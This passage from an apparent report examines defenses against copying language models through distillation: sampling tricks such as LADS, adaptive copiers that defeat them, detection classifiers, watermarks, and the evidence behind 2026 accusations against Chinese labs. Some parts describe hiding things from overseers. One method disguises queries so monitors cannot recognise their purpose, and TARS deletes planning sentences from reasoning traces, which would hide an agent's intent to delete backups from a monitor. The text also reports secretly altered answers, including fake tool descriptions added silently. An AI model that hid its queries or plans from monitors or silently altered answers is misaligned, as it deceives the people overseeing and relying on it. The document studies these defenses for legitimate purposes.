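*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) leaves the probabilities of the target's tokens unchanged and changes the random numbers that the service uses to choose among them. A computer generates these numbers from a seed, and normally each request gets a new seed. The method, called LADS, sorts questions by topic and derives the seed from the topic and from how many questions on it the account has already asked. The fifth algebra question from one account therefore gets the same seed as the fifth from any other account. A customer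 with one account sees the same variety of answers as before, but a copier who sends similar questions through many accounts gets answers that resemble one another.

Diao and colleagues first analyze a model that takes no questions and only produces samples. If 50 accounts each collect 20,000 samples from it, the copier pays for a million samples but gets only 20,000 different ones. This makes the theoretical bound on how much worse the surrogate does on new data than on its training data √50 times as large, or about 7 times. When the model takes questions, the bound depends on the number of topics, and LADS helps most when the copier has far more accounts than topics.

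In the experiments with language models, the target was Qwen3.5-397B, and every question had ten differently worded versions:

| Test | Surrogate | Before training | Ordinary answers | LADS answers | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
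| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

The copier kept more than half of the gain in every case, so copying would still have been worthwhile. In an image experiment, a standard measure of how unrealistic the surrogate's pictures looked rose from 8.5 to 29.8 when accounts shared all their randomness, but only to 9.2 when they shared 70% of it and the provider assigned three requests in ten to a random topic. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that a copier who works out how the provider groups questions could weaken the defense further.

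### Tests against a copier who adapts

Most of these results assume a passive copier, who asks each question once and trains on the answer. Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on 5,231 GSM8K problems with the models and training setup of the original experiments, and changed only what the copier could do. The defense lowered the surrogate's accuracy by about 40% against a passive copier, but by only a few percent against a more active one. At the three mildest settings, a copier who made twice as many queries as there were problems recovered almost all the lost accuracy. When the interface also let the copier write the opening words of the reply, the protection nearly disappeared at every setting that left the target at least 70% accurate.

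The larger query budget is realistic because the defense makes the target wrong more often, so honest customers also have to ask again. Libon and colleagues calculated how many queries such a customer would need to get correct answers. At the stronger settings, a copier with that budget recovered nearly everything.

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, treat the defense as a game in which the provider first alters its answers and the copier then makes the best use of them. Their adaptive copier sends no extra queries. It only gives more weight to the answers that teach its surrogate most, so a copier with more options could do at least as well. They also propose a cheaper defense, called Product-of-Experts, which draws tokens from a blend of the target and a proxy surrogate:

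p′(y) ∝ p(y | target)^(1−γ) · p(y | proxy)^γ

A larger γ gives the proxy more influence and removes more of what the target knows and the proxy doesn't. The results on GSM8K were:

| Defense | Target's accuracy | Surrogate of a passive copier | Surrogate of an adaptive copier | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 57.2% | 56.7% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34.3% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
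| Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39.3% | 49.5% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 23 points against the passive copier, and lowered the target's by 5. Against the adaptive copier, the surrogate lost only 5 points, about as much as the target. Product-of-Experts lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 18 points when the copier was passive and by 7 when it adapted. On MATH, where the undefended surrogate scored only 15%, each defense lowered its accuracy by about 6 points against the passive copier and about 2 against the adaptive one.

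Further training can also undo the damage. Javaheri and colleagues trained small surrogates on answers altered by antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the target's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. After reinforcement learning, the surrogates from the two weaker settings performed almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers, and better than one trained without the target's answers. Only the strongest setting left lasting damage, mainly because the target had become a very bad teacher. Javaheri and colleagues think even the 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service. Their surrogates had only half a billion parameters and were trained only on mathematics, so the result may differ for a large laboratory's models.

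Trace rewriting has held up in the adaptive tests that its inventors ran. A surrogate did even worse when trained on paraphrases of the rewritten solutions than when trained on the rewritten solutions themselves. However, the paraphraser, Parrot, is simple and works sentence by sentence. Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that a stronger paraphraser, DIPPER, also failed against stylistic corruption, but that a general 14-billion-parameter language model made the altered solutions easy to learn from again. The surrogate then learned more from some styles than before, probably because those solutions were longer and contained more information. Trace rewriting needs to be tested against a similarly capable model before a provider relies on it.

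A provider that evaluates such a defense should therefore let testers choose their strategy after learning how the defense works, and have them test it on the interface customers will use. It should train the surrogate further with reinforcement learning and compare it with a surrogate that never saw the target's answers, because a copier will keep copying as long as the altered answers still help. It should also measure running time and readability separately. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rate whether a reader could identify and check each step of a solution, and compared 30 of its ratings with a person's. Solutions produced with Product-of-Experts got better ratings than those produced with antidistillation sampling, although the target was about equally accurate under both.

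### When the suspect is an honest user

A September 2026 joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA recommends subtly altering responses to suspected copiers. Altering only those responses spares most customers the loss of quality. Ngo and Chattopadhyay designed stylistic corruption for such use. They argue that secrecy makes it more effective than a ban, because a copier who doesn't notice the corruption keeps paying for data instead of opening new accounts, and discovers that the data is useless only after training a surrogate model on it.

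At least one AI service has already altered content secretly. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the service silently added descriptions of fake tools to the model's instructions.

Secretly altering answers harms honest users in the same way as it harms copiers. A customer whose request a classifier blocks by mistake can see that something went wrong and complain, but one who receives altered answers may rely on them. Ngo and Chattopadhyay print part of a jargon-style solution to a school mathematics problem, in which the money a girl still needs becomes "the requisite accretion of monetary quanta", although the instructions had asked for plain, everyday English. Most people would notice that, but they could more easily miss the error in another example, where strong steering made the model round too early and answer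 $9.96 instead of $10. Ngo and Chattopadhyay leave the harm to wrongly suspected users for later work.

Their results suggest that such mistakes could be common. In a simulation of imperfect detection, the provider had to alter at least 75% of the surrogate's training answers to clearly lower its accuracy. Altering 50% or less had almost no effect. A provider would have to catch most of a copier's requests, and a detector sensitive enough to do that will usually flag more honest users too.

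Auditors are especially likely to be mistaken for copiers, because they send large numbers of invented inputs and vary them systematically, as Han and colleagues did with their 20,000 patients. Suppose a lender's service makes this mistake and secretly reverses one in ten of the decisions it sends an auditor, chosen at random. If the model approves 60% of men and 50% of equally qualified women, the auditor sees approval rates of 58% and 50%, a gap of 8 points instead of 10.

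The same alterations can make a fair model look inconsistent. A model that ignores sex should give the same decision on two applications that differ only in sex. If the service reverses one decision in ten, 18% of such pairs get different decisions. Checking a surrogate on fresh inputs would not reveal the problem, because the service alters those answers as well. Query access is an auditor's best protection against a misleading surrogate only if the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else.

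Altered answers could also mislead evaluators who test for dangerous abilities. If these answers are wrong more often, a model may appear less capable of, for example, writing software exploits than it is for users the provider doesn't suspect.

### Whether an altered answer still explains

An auditor can still use noisy answers to explain a model if the service discloses how much noise it adds. If the auditor knows that the lender reverses 10% of decisions at random, they can divide the observed gap of 8 points by 1 − 2 × 0.1 to get the true gap of 10. The auditor then only needs to make more queries to offset the noise. Without knowing the noise rate, the auditor cannot make this correction.

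LADS also preserves explanations for an ordinary user, because each answer is as likely as it would be from the unaltered model. But it can mislead researchers who send similar questions through several accounts to measure how much the model's answers vary. Diao and colleagues recommend giving these researchers separate access without the defense.

The case is much weaker for edited reasoning. Hartman and colleagues propose TARS, a defense that deletes sentences that strongly influence the rest of a reasoning trace, starting with those where the model expresses doubt, plans or checks its work. The final answer stays the same, so the target loses nothing under the accuracy conditions. But with up to 30 sentences deleted, a language model's rating of the traces' coherence, fluency and completeness fell from 4.62 to 2.56 on MATH and from 4.89 to 1.06 on GSM8K.

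Readability ratings understate what a reader can lose. In the example of the agent that needs disk space, "I'll delete them to make room" is a plan, the kind of sentence that TARS removes early. A company monitoring the shortened trace would see that backups take up most of the disk but not that the agent intends to delete them. Removing expressions of doubt would also make the model look more certain than its full reasoning suggests. When another model rewrites a solution, the new version may be well written and argue correctly for the answer, but it is poor evidence of how the target model reached it.

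With stylistic corruption, the target writes the text itself, so the text may describe how the target reached that answer. But the provider has changed the target's internal activity, so an auditor who wants to know how the target treats other customers has unknowingly studied a different version.

A provider can openly refuse to answer questions on a sensitive subject, which protects the information without deceiving anyone. Javaheri and colleagues consider this a sensible trade-off for narrow areas such as cybersecurity, where Claude Fable 5's safeguards reportedly stopped a rival's attempt to copy the model's abilities. A researcher who is refused knows that information is missing and can apply for access.

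## Detecting copying while it is under way

A provider that refuses or alters answers only for suspected copiers must first identify them, which it can rarely do from a single request. In February 2026, Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt that copiers had used. It asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any business might send such a prompt, but this one became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability.

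### What a provider can observe

Within one account, a provider can check how varied the inputs are. A law firm's requests vary with its cases, while requests from someone copying the model tend to repeat a template and concentrate on whatever is most useful for training. Across accounts, the provider can look for shared templates and for links in payment and network data. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times.

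Heavy use is another sign of copying. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI also advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with unusually high use for their price. The agencies say that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They say that copiers spread their work over several providers and cloud platforms, so those providers and platforms need to compare what they see.

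All these signs can have innocent causes. Employees of one company share a payment card and an office network, and a new product can bring heavy traffic on its first day. Copiers also use stolen access keys, in which case the payment and network history belongs to an honest customer.

### An early statistical detector

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed a general method to detect extraction by examining only the inputs. For each new picture that an account sends to a classifier, the method measures the distance to the most similar earlier picture in the same class. With ordinary pictures, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Many early attacks created new queries by shifting earlier ones a fixed amount, which distorts the curve. For example, suppose an ordinary user's distances mostly lie between 8 and 12. If a copier makes half of its pictures by moving earlier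 ones a distance of 2, its distances have a second peak at 2. The paper reported that the method detected all earlier extraction attacks without a false alarm.

Later attacks didn't leave this trace. *D-ADD* (2025) found that PRADA still worked against attacks that slightly alter pictures, but not against KnockoffNets, which sends real pictures from an unrelated collection. In one test, the copier sent pictures of clothes to a classifier of handwritten digits. No customer would do that, but PRADA missed it because it checks only the distances between pictures, and those looked normal. PRADA also missed two attacks that use a second network to generate pictures.

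A provider could separately check whether the inputs suit the task. This would help protect a digit classifier, but almost any text is a plausible input for a language model. PRADA also examines one account at a time, so a copier who divides the queries among thousands of accounts leaves too few distances between queries in each account to show a pattern.

### What providers reported in 2026

Anthropic uses classifiers to look for extraction in requests, and separate tools to look for coordination between accounts. According to its September report, it tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organization and act against them together. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic can also require users to verify their identity, and bans accounts that don't. By October it had banned tens of thousands of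 accounts connected with distillation, some of them less than two hours after their attack began, as 许 reports.

OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, and closes entire networks at once, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report. These counts measure enforcement but not how much copying it prevents, since a copier may replace the accounts. Outsiders also can do little to check whom the companies caught. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI linked part of one campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

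The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate hearing in April that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all disclosed distillation by Chinese companies on their services. Anthropic's disclosure was the most detailed.

Anthropic estimates that copiers now obtain 90% to 99% less data, but this includes the effect of protecting Claude's reasoning, so it is unclear how much detection contributed. The false alarm rate of Anthropic's classifier is under 0.1% for blocked requests, but this figure does not cover closed accounts.

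This classifier has two stages. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the advantage of such a design for a different purpose, blocking harmful content. The first stage uses little compute and screens everything. It can raise many false alarms because they only lead to a closer look by a more accurate second stage. If the first stage flags 5% of ordinary requests and the second wrongly blocks 2% of those, the overall false alarm rate is 0.1%.

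### Rare copying and frequent false alarms

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces mostly false alarms if copying is rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is extraction, and a classifier catches 90% of extraction requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million requests, it would flag 90 of the 100 extraction requests and about 1,000 of the 999,900 ordinary ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct. If 1 request in 100 were extraction, about 90% would be correct. Neither the true share of requests that are extraction nor the share of extraction that Anthropic's classifier catches is public.

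A provider can do much better by counting flags per account. The accounts that Anthropic described in February had sent an average of about 670 requests each. If an account only copies, the same classifier would flag about 600 of its 670 requests. It would flag fewer than one, on average, in 670 requests from an ordinary user. If the classifier's errors are independent, a provider that set the threshold at ten flags would catch almost every such copier and wrongly accuse about three ordinary users in a billion.

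But errors are not independent when a customer sends the same type of request every day. Suppose 1% of honest customers do work that resembles extraction, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of their requests but only 0.05% of requests from other honest customers. The average is still 0.1%. The table shows how many flags different accounts would produce.

| Account | Requests | Extraction requests | Expected flags |
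|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 670 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Honest user whose work resembles extraction | 670 | 0 | 34 |
| Copier | 670 | 670 | 603 |
| Reseller's account with 5% extraction | 670 | 34 | 31 |
| Copier who uses many accounts | 6 | 6 | 5.4 |

If every account sends 670 requests and copiers send only copying requests, a million accounts include 100 copiers and about 10,000 of these unlucky honest users. If ten flags were enough for an accusation, nearly all of both groups would be accused, and only about 1% of the accusations would be correct. Raising the threshold to 300 would clear the honest users and still catch the copiers, but it would miss the reseller's account, which mixes copying with other customers' requests. The network of 20,000 accounts that Anthropic found also mixed the two.

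Spreading the work over more accounts leaves less evidence in each. With only one request per account, the provider is again right only 8% of the time. Six requests per account would still produce enough flags if the classifier caught 90% of individual extraction requests, but that is unlikely for prompts as ordinary as the data analyst's. If it catches only 1%, an account with 670 requests produces about 7 flags, and one with six usually produces none.

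The provider then has to combine accounts. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts, for example, sent almost 300,000 requests, or about 56 each. At a 1% catch rate, each account would produce an average of 0.6 flags. Together they would produce about 3,000 flags, compared with 300 for the same number of ordinary requests. But to add up the flags, the provider must already know which accounts belong together, which is why payment and network links matter so much. Combining accounts also creates a new risk for honest users, since someone who shares a reseller or a network address with a copier may lose access too.

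### A theoretical limit

For some models, a copier can disguise queries so well that no efficient monitor can recognize their purpose. In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) studied someone who learns a function by querying it while an observer reads every query and answer. The learner obtains a good surrogate, but the observer learns no more about the function or the surrogate than some random examples would have revealed. One motive was to let drug companies outsource experiments without revealing what they were looking for. The method also applies when a customer copies a model while its provider monitors the queries.

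Suppose a model takes four bits and returns 1 if an odd number of certain secret bits, here the first and third, are 1. A learner could test the first bit directly by sending 1000, but a monitor might notice someone testing one bit at a time. The learner has already sent two random inputs, 0110 and 1101, and received 1 for both. It adds these to 1000 bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, and sends the result, 0011, which looks as random as the others. The model returns 1. The two earlier answers cancel under the same addition, so the answer for 1000 must be 1, which means the first bit is one of the secret bits.

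A monitor could reverse this simple disguise with algebra, so the learner also flips some bits at random. The flips make some results wrong, but the learner can correct for that by repeating the procedure. To undo the disguise, the monitor would now have to solve learning parity with noise (LPN), a problem that cryptographers assume no efficient algorithm can solve.

Canetti and Karchmer prove this for three tasks, all with inputs made of n bits:

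- learning a noisy version of the function in the example
- finding which small groups of bits, up to roughly log n of them, have an odd-or-even count that noticeably predicts the answers of any yes-or-no function
- building a surrogate nearly as accurate as the best decision tree of polynomial size, meaning a tree whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of n

The last two proofs assume that LPN defeats even some algorithms too slow to count as efficient.

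In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) studied defenses that judge callers by the distribution of their queries. Such a defense should let honest callers use the model freely and stop copiers from reconstructing it. Karchmer showed that, if learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard, no efficient defense of this type can guarantee both for polynomial-size decision trees.

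The theorem concerns queries that a caller can choose bit by bit. The disguised queries look like random strings, so they blend in only where honest callers' inputs look random too. A lender, for example, would notice applications from 20-year-olds with 30 years in the same job. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks in general, language models that take text, or monitors that use payment records, network addresses or the number of requests. A polynomial number of queries can also be too many to make in practice.

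Copiers of language models can disguise their queries more simply. Moonshot forwarded requests from its own customers, so their content was not unusual. A monitor that read only the text would have found little, but Anthropic could still trace the network of accounts.

Detection can therefore be worthwhile even when it is uncertain, because it makes copying harder. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, each account sent about 860 exchanges a day, or roughly 70 in two hours. If Anthropic closed every such account within two hours, collecting a million exchanges would take about 14,000 accounts. Collecting the 59,000 answers from which the s1 researchers chose their training set would take only about 830. Fast enforcement therefore hinders a large campaign much more than a small, well-planned one.

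### Researchers who look like copiers

An interpretability study has many of the features that Anthropic lists as hallmarks of distillation. Han and colleagues' study, for example, used 20,000 nearly identical kidney questions. PRADA would probably flag LIME's queries, which lie close together because they are altered copies of one document, but miss a thief who uses KnockoffNets. Safety researchers who ask a model to explain its thinking also resemble copiers who want its reasoning.

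Some researchers do use distillation. Interconnects says that Ai2, a research institute, trained its Olmo models partly on the outputs of closed models, and calls such use a long-standing gray area. A classifier that flags this work as distillation is correct, but the provider still has to decide whether to allow it.

KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) describes what may be a mistaken accusation. An anonymous user of the forum Hacker News wrote in November that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The company trains no models, according to the post, and the cause may have been automatic tests it runs whenever it changes its AI settings. Such tests send many similar requests and store the answers, as someone copying a model would. Nobody has confirmed the story, and other forum users suggested that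 someone had stolen the company's access key. KIberblick recommends using separate keys for tests and recording each key's purpose, which would also help a researcher answer an accusation.

A provider could reduce such mistakes by considering what a surrogate could learn from the answers. A surrogate trained on 20,000 estimates of kidney function would learn little beyond that one skill, while 20,000 worked solutions to programming problems are valuable training data. This check would protect many audits, but not studies of how models program or reason.

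Registration would let researchers state their purpose in advance. Suppose a provider's system flags 100 copiers and 50 research projects. If the provider closes all 150 accounts, a third of the closures are mistakes. If 45 of the projects have registered and the provider exempts them, only 5 of the 105 closures are mistakes. But if ten copiers register as researchers, the exemption protects them too. This is a realistic danger, because Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited its programs for education, security research and startups. It has since tightened verification for all three.

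A registered project should therefore have a verified owner, a declared range of questions and a limit on the number of queries. The provider could then let the kidney study continue unless the researcher started asking for programming solutions. Registration alone would not determine whether the researcher is protected from legal claims.

It would also tell the provider who is auditing it and what they are looking for, so a dishonest provider could give those accounts better answers. Canetti and Karchmer's work suggests a partial remedy. They also studied an observer who changes the answers, and had the learner mix in queries whose answers it already knew, disguised so that the observer could not tell them from the rest. An auditor could similarly resubmit real applications that the lender had already decided. If the lender secretly reversed one answer in ten, 50 such checks would miss it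 only about 0.5% of the time, unless the lender recognized the applications. The checks would not reveal a lender that gave auditors honest answers but treated some real applicants worse, so an auditor also needs to send some queries from accounts that the lender cannot connect with the audit.

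## Proving that a model was copied, and acting on it

A provider can close an account based on its queries alone. To accuse a company of building a model from the answers, the provider also needs evidence that the company trained on them. One way to get that evidence is to watermark the answers with a statistical signal that only the provider can read, then look for the signal in the suspected surrogate.

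### Counting favored tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described the best-known watermark for text in 2023. Before the target writes each token, a secret key and the preceding token select half of the vocabulary, and the service adds a small bonus to the logits of that half. The favored half might include "total" and "sum" but not "amount" after "the", and it would be different after "a". Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can work out the favored half at every position and count how many tokens belong to it.

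In text written without the key, about half the tokens should be favored. If G of N tokens are favored, the excess in standard deviations is

z = (G − N/2) / (√N / 2)

An unmarked text of 1,000 tokens is expected to contain 500 favored tokens, with a standard deviation of 15.8. If a text contains 560, z is 60 / 15.8, or about 3.8. About one unmarked text in 13,500 would have a count that high by chance.

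| Favored tokens out of 1,000 | z | Chance of this many in unmarked text | False alarms expected in 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 526 | 1.6 | 5% | 500 |
| 537 | 2.3 | 1% | 100 |
| 560 | 3.8 | 0.007% | 0.7 |
| 575 | 4.7 | 0.0001% | 0.01 |

A provider that checks 100 models with 100 sets of prompts runs 10,000 tests. If it reported only its strongest result, even a z-score of 3.8 would mean little, because the provider would expect about one such result by chance even if no model had been copied. Anyone judging an accusation therefore needs to know how many tests the accuser ran.

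The formula also holds only if the tokens are independent, and repeated word pairs are not. Suppose the 1,000 tokens consist of only 250 different word pairs, each appearing four times. The text then provides only 250 independent trials, so z falls to 1.9 and the chance of a false alarm rises from 0.007% to about 3%. Counting each word pair only once avoids this error.

Watermarks are weaker in predictable text. If the favored half of the vocabulary would normally get 50% of the probability, a bonus of 1 raises its share to 73%. But if the model is 99% sure of one token and that token is not favored, the model still writes it 97% of the time. Calculations and program code contain many tokens this predictable, so the watermark tends to be weakest in the answers that copiers most want.

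### When the signal survives in a surrogate

A surrogate trained on watermarked text may start to favor the same tokens, although its developers never had the key. Sander and colleagues called such watermarks "radioactive" in 2024. According to Diao and colleagues' summary of the result, a tester can detect traces of the signal in the surrogate even if only a small part of the training data was watermarked. In one of Sander and colleagues' experiments, 5% was enough to bring the chance of a false alarm below 1 in 100,000. The tester in that experiment had the surrogate's weights and could check which tokens it favored at every position of a chosen text. Without the weights, a tester has to collect text that the surrogate writes.

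Whether the surrogate learns the signal depends on how often the same choice recurs in its training data. If the favored half depends only on the preceding token, the data contains thousands of examples of what the target writes after "the", and the surrogate can learn the bias. If the favored half depends on the preceding four tokens, most combinations appear once or never, so the surrogate has little to learn from. The first design is therefore better for catching copiers, but it also makes the rule easier for a copier to work out from the target's answers.

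The signal is usually weaker in the surrogate than in the target's own text, so the tester needs more tokens to detect it. The table lists the number of tokens needed to reach a z-score of 3.8.

| Favored tokens in the surrogate's text | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 56% | 1,000 |
| 52% | 9,000 |
| 51% | 36,000 |
| 50.5% | 144,000 |

If the excess is half as large, detecting it takes four times as much text. Collecting that much is practical for most models that anyone can download or query, so a weak signal is less of an obstacle than a copier who removes the signal.

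Pan and colleagues tested watermark removal in 2025, in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* They found that a copier could remove the watermark before training, by using its rule to rewrite the answers, or after training, by correcting the surrogate's choice of tokens as it generates text. The second method largely preserved what the surrogate had learned. A negative watermark test therefore doesn't clear a suspect, though a positive one is still informative because removing a watermark cannot create one in an innocent model.

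Antidistillation Fingerprinting, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2026, is designed to produce a signal that surrogates learn more reliably than ordinary watermarks, which reach a surrogate as a side effect. It uses the proxy surrogate from antidistillation sampling to choose tokens that should leave the strongest trace after training. Xu and colleagues reported more confident detection for the same loss of answer quality, even when they didn't know the surrogate's architecture. Before relying on the method, a provider should test it against a copier who knows about the fingerprint and rewrites the answers.

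Diao and colleagues point out that watermarks help with attribution and legal action but do not prevent distillation, and that most of them alter the target's answers. These changes are milder than those made by defenses meant to make answers useless for training, but they could still slightly skew an auditor's measurement of how often a model uses certain words.

### Watermarks in classifiers

A classifier returns labels, which have no wording to adjust. DAWN, which Szyller, Atli and colleagues presented in 2019, instead returns wrong labels for under 0.5% of queries and records those queries and labels. A surrogate trained on the answers tends to memorize the wrong labels. To test a suspected surrogate, the owner sends it the recorded queries and counts how many of the wrong labels it repeats.

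Suppose a classifier with ten classes has given one customer 100 deliberately wrong labels. An unrelated model that makes random errors would match at most about ten of them on average, with a standard deviation of three. A surrogate that matches 60 is almost certainly a copy. Each customer gets a different set of wrong labels, so the test can also identify whose queries the copier used. However, honest customers also get up to one wrong answer in 200, which might be acceptable for sorting holiday pictures but not for reading X-rays.

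An older approach does not alter the answers customers receive. Instead, the owner trains the target to give a strange answer to a few secret inputs, such as pictures with a small mark in one corner. This identifies stolen weights, but a copier never sends the secret inputs, so the surrogate never learns the strange answers. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with entangled watermarks. They trained the target to process the secret inputs with the same internal features as ordinary ones, so that a surrogate trained to imitate the ordinary behavior learns the strange answers too. They could claim ownership with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries to a surrogate, and the target lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on average.

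A confidence of 95% is too low for a public accusation. At that threshold, an owner who tested 20 innocent models would accuse one of them on average. Querying the same suspect more times can lower the error rate.

### Tests without a planted signal

An owner who planted no identifying mark in the target model can still compare its answers with the suspect's. Close agreement alone proves little, because models trained on similar data agree anyway. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiment, networks that had never seen each other's answers agreed on about 93% of ordinary clothing pictures. The comparison therefore needs controls, which are models of similar ability that did not learn from the target.

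Suppose the suspect gives the same next word as the target on 640 of 1,000 prompts, and ten control models do so on between 560 and 620. The suspect is the most similar of the eleven, but an unrelated model would also come first one time in 11, so this ranking alone has a false-positive rate of 9%. Lowering the rate to 1% would take 99 controls. There are not that many independently developed language models of high ability, and most were trained on much of the same web text. Choosing prompts on which unrelated models rarely agree makes the test more sensitive, but the owner should choose them before seeing the suspect's answers.

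Some provenance tests look for stolen or modified weights instead. Finlayson and colleagues likened a model's set of outputs to a signature, which would show that a company was running someone else's model. It would not reveal a surrogate, because a surrogate has its own last layer.

### The innocent route through the web

People post chatbot answers on forums, in code repositories and on their own websites, and developers collect these pages to train new models. In December 2024, for example, users found that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT. DeepSeek might have trained it on answers that it had requested from ChatGPT, or on conversations that other people had published. A watermark can reach a model the same way, or through a published data set or an open model that someone else trained on the target's answers.

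A small false-positive rate does not solve this problem. The 0.007% in the first example is the chance of seeing the signal in a model that was never trained on watermarked text. A model trained on such text from the web carries a real signal, even though its developer may never have queried the target.

A provider can narrow down the possibilities with a second key that it uses only for accounts it suspects. The results of testing 10,000 tokens from each of two models might look like this:

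| Model tested | Favored under the general key | Favored under the reserved key |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected surrogate | 5,200 (z = 4.0) | 5,300 (z = 6.0) |
| Unrelated model trained on recent web text | 5,190 (z = 3.8) | 5,010 (z = 0.2) |

The general signal appears in both models, so both could have picked it up from the web. The reserved signal appears only in the suspect model, which suggests that answers sent to the suspicious accounts reached its training data. This doesn't show who controlled the accounts, though. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations, and a model trained on those would also carry a signal reserved for the sellers' accounts. A watermark in hidden reasoning would be stronger evidence than one in ordinary answers, because little hidden reasoning should appear on the web.

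### Evidence of access and evidence of training

Most of the public evidence against Chinese laboratories comes from access logs. These can show what an account asked for and, combined with payment and network data, who probably controlled it, but not whether a laboratory used the answers to train a model, test its own models or write its own software. In a memo to US lawmakers in February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) describes the evidence as accounts linked to DeepSeek employees and "obfuscated methods" of getting around OpenAI's defenses. OpenAI also said in the memo that Chinese companies and university laboratories used the models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for building competitors, which is a claim about what someone could do with the answers.

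In its report of September 30, 2026, OpenAI was similarly careful, calling the attempts to obtain its models' protected reasoning "consistent with adversarial distillation". According to Johnson, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI stopped the operation. The company was not sure that all this activity was connected, and attributed only a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so people with no link to Moonshot could evidently find it too. OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution, and told Johnson that it would share nothing more "for security reasons".

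The secrecy is understandable, because publishing the details would help copiers avoid detection, but it prevents outsiders from checking the claim. The report is decent evidence that someone systematically sought hidden reasoning, and weaker evidence that Moonshot was responsible. It does not establish that any Moonshot model learned from what they obtained.

### The September advisory

In a joint advisory published on September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also listed the models allegedly used for individual products, saying, for example, that Moonshot used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3.

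These claims are about training, so access logs alone cannot support them. The agencies may have supporting evidence from intercepted messages or informants, and they would have good reasons not to publish it. But the passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot describe no watermark test, comparison of outputs or internal document, so readers have to trust the agencies.

The entry on DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out after that. DeepSeek did keep releasing new versions under the same names, however, and those could have used later sources:

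| Source named in the advisory | Released | DeepSeek version that could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023–2024 | Original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | R1-0528 (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1 at the earliest, within about two weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

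Later versions can therefore explain the list of models, but not the period. DeepSeek could not have collected answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, because Anthropic had not yet released it, so the list, the period, or both must be wrong. The mistake may be only a careless summary of a longer campaign, and it doesn't show that the campaign never happened. But it does make the advisory unreliable as evidence that DeepSeek used Claude or GPT-5 to build the original R1, the model that made the company famous.

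Some of the other entries cover conduct that is not extraction. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with downloadable weights under a permissive license, so Moonshot could run it on its own computers without an OpenAI account. The advisory also says that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development. This may have broken Anthropic's rules on who can use the product, but it is different from training a surrogate on Claude Code's answers.

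### Other accusations and the replies

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models, according to a Chinese financial news report (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Records from such a platform would be much better evidence than access logs, because they could show which answers were used in which training run.

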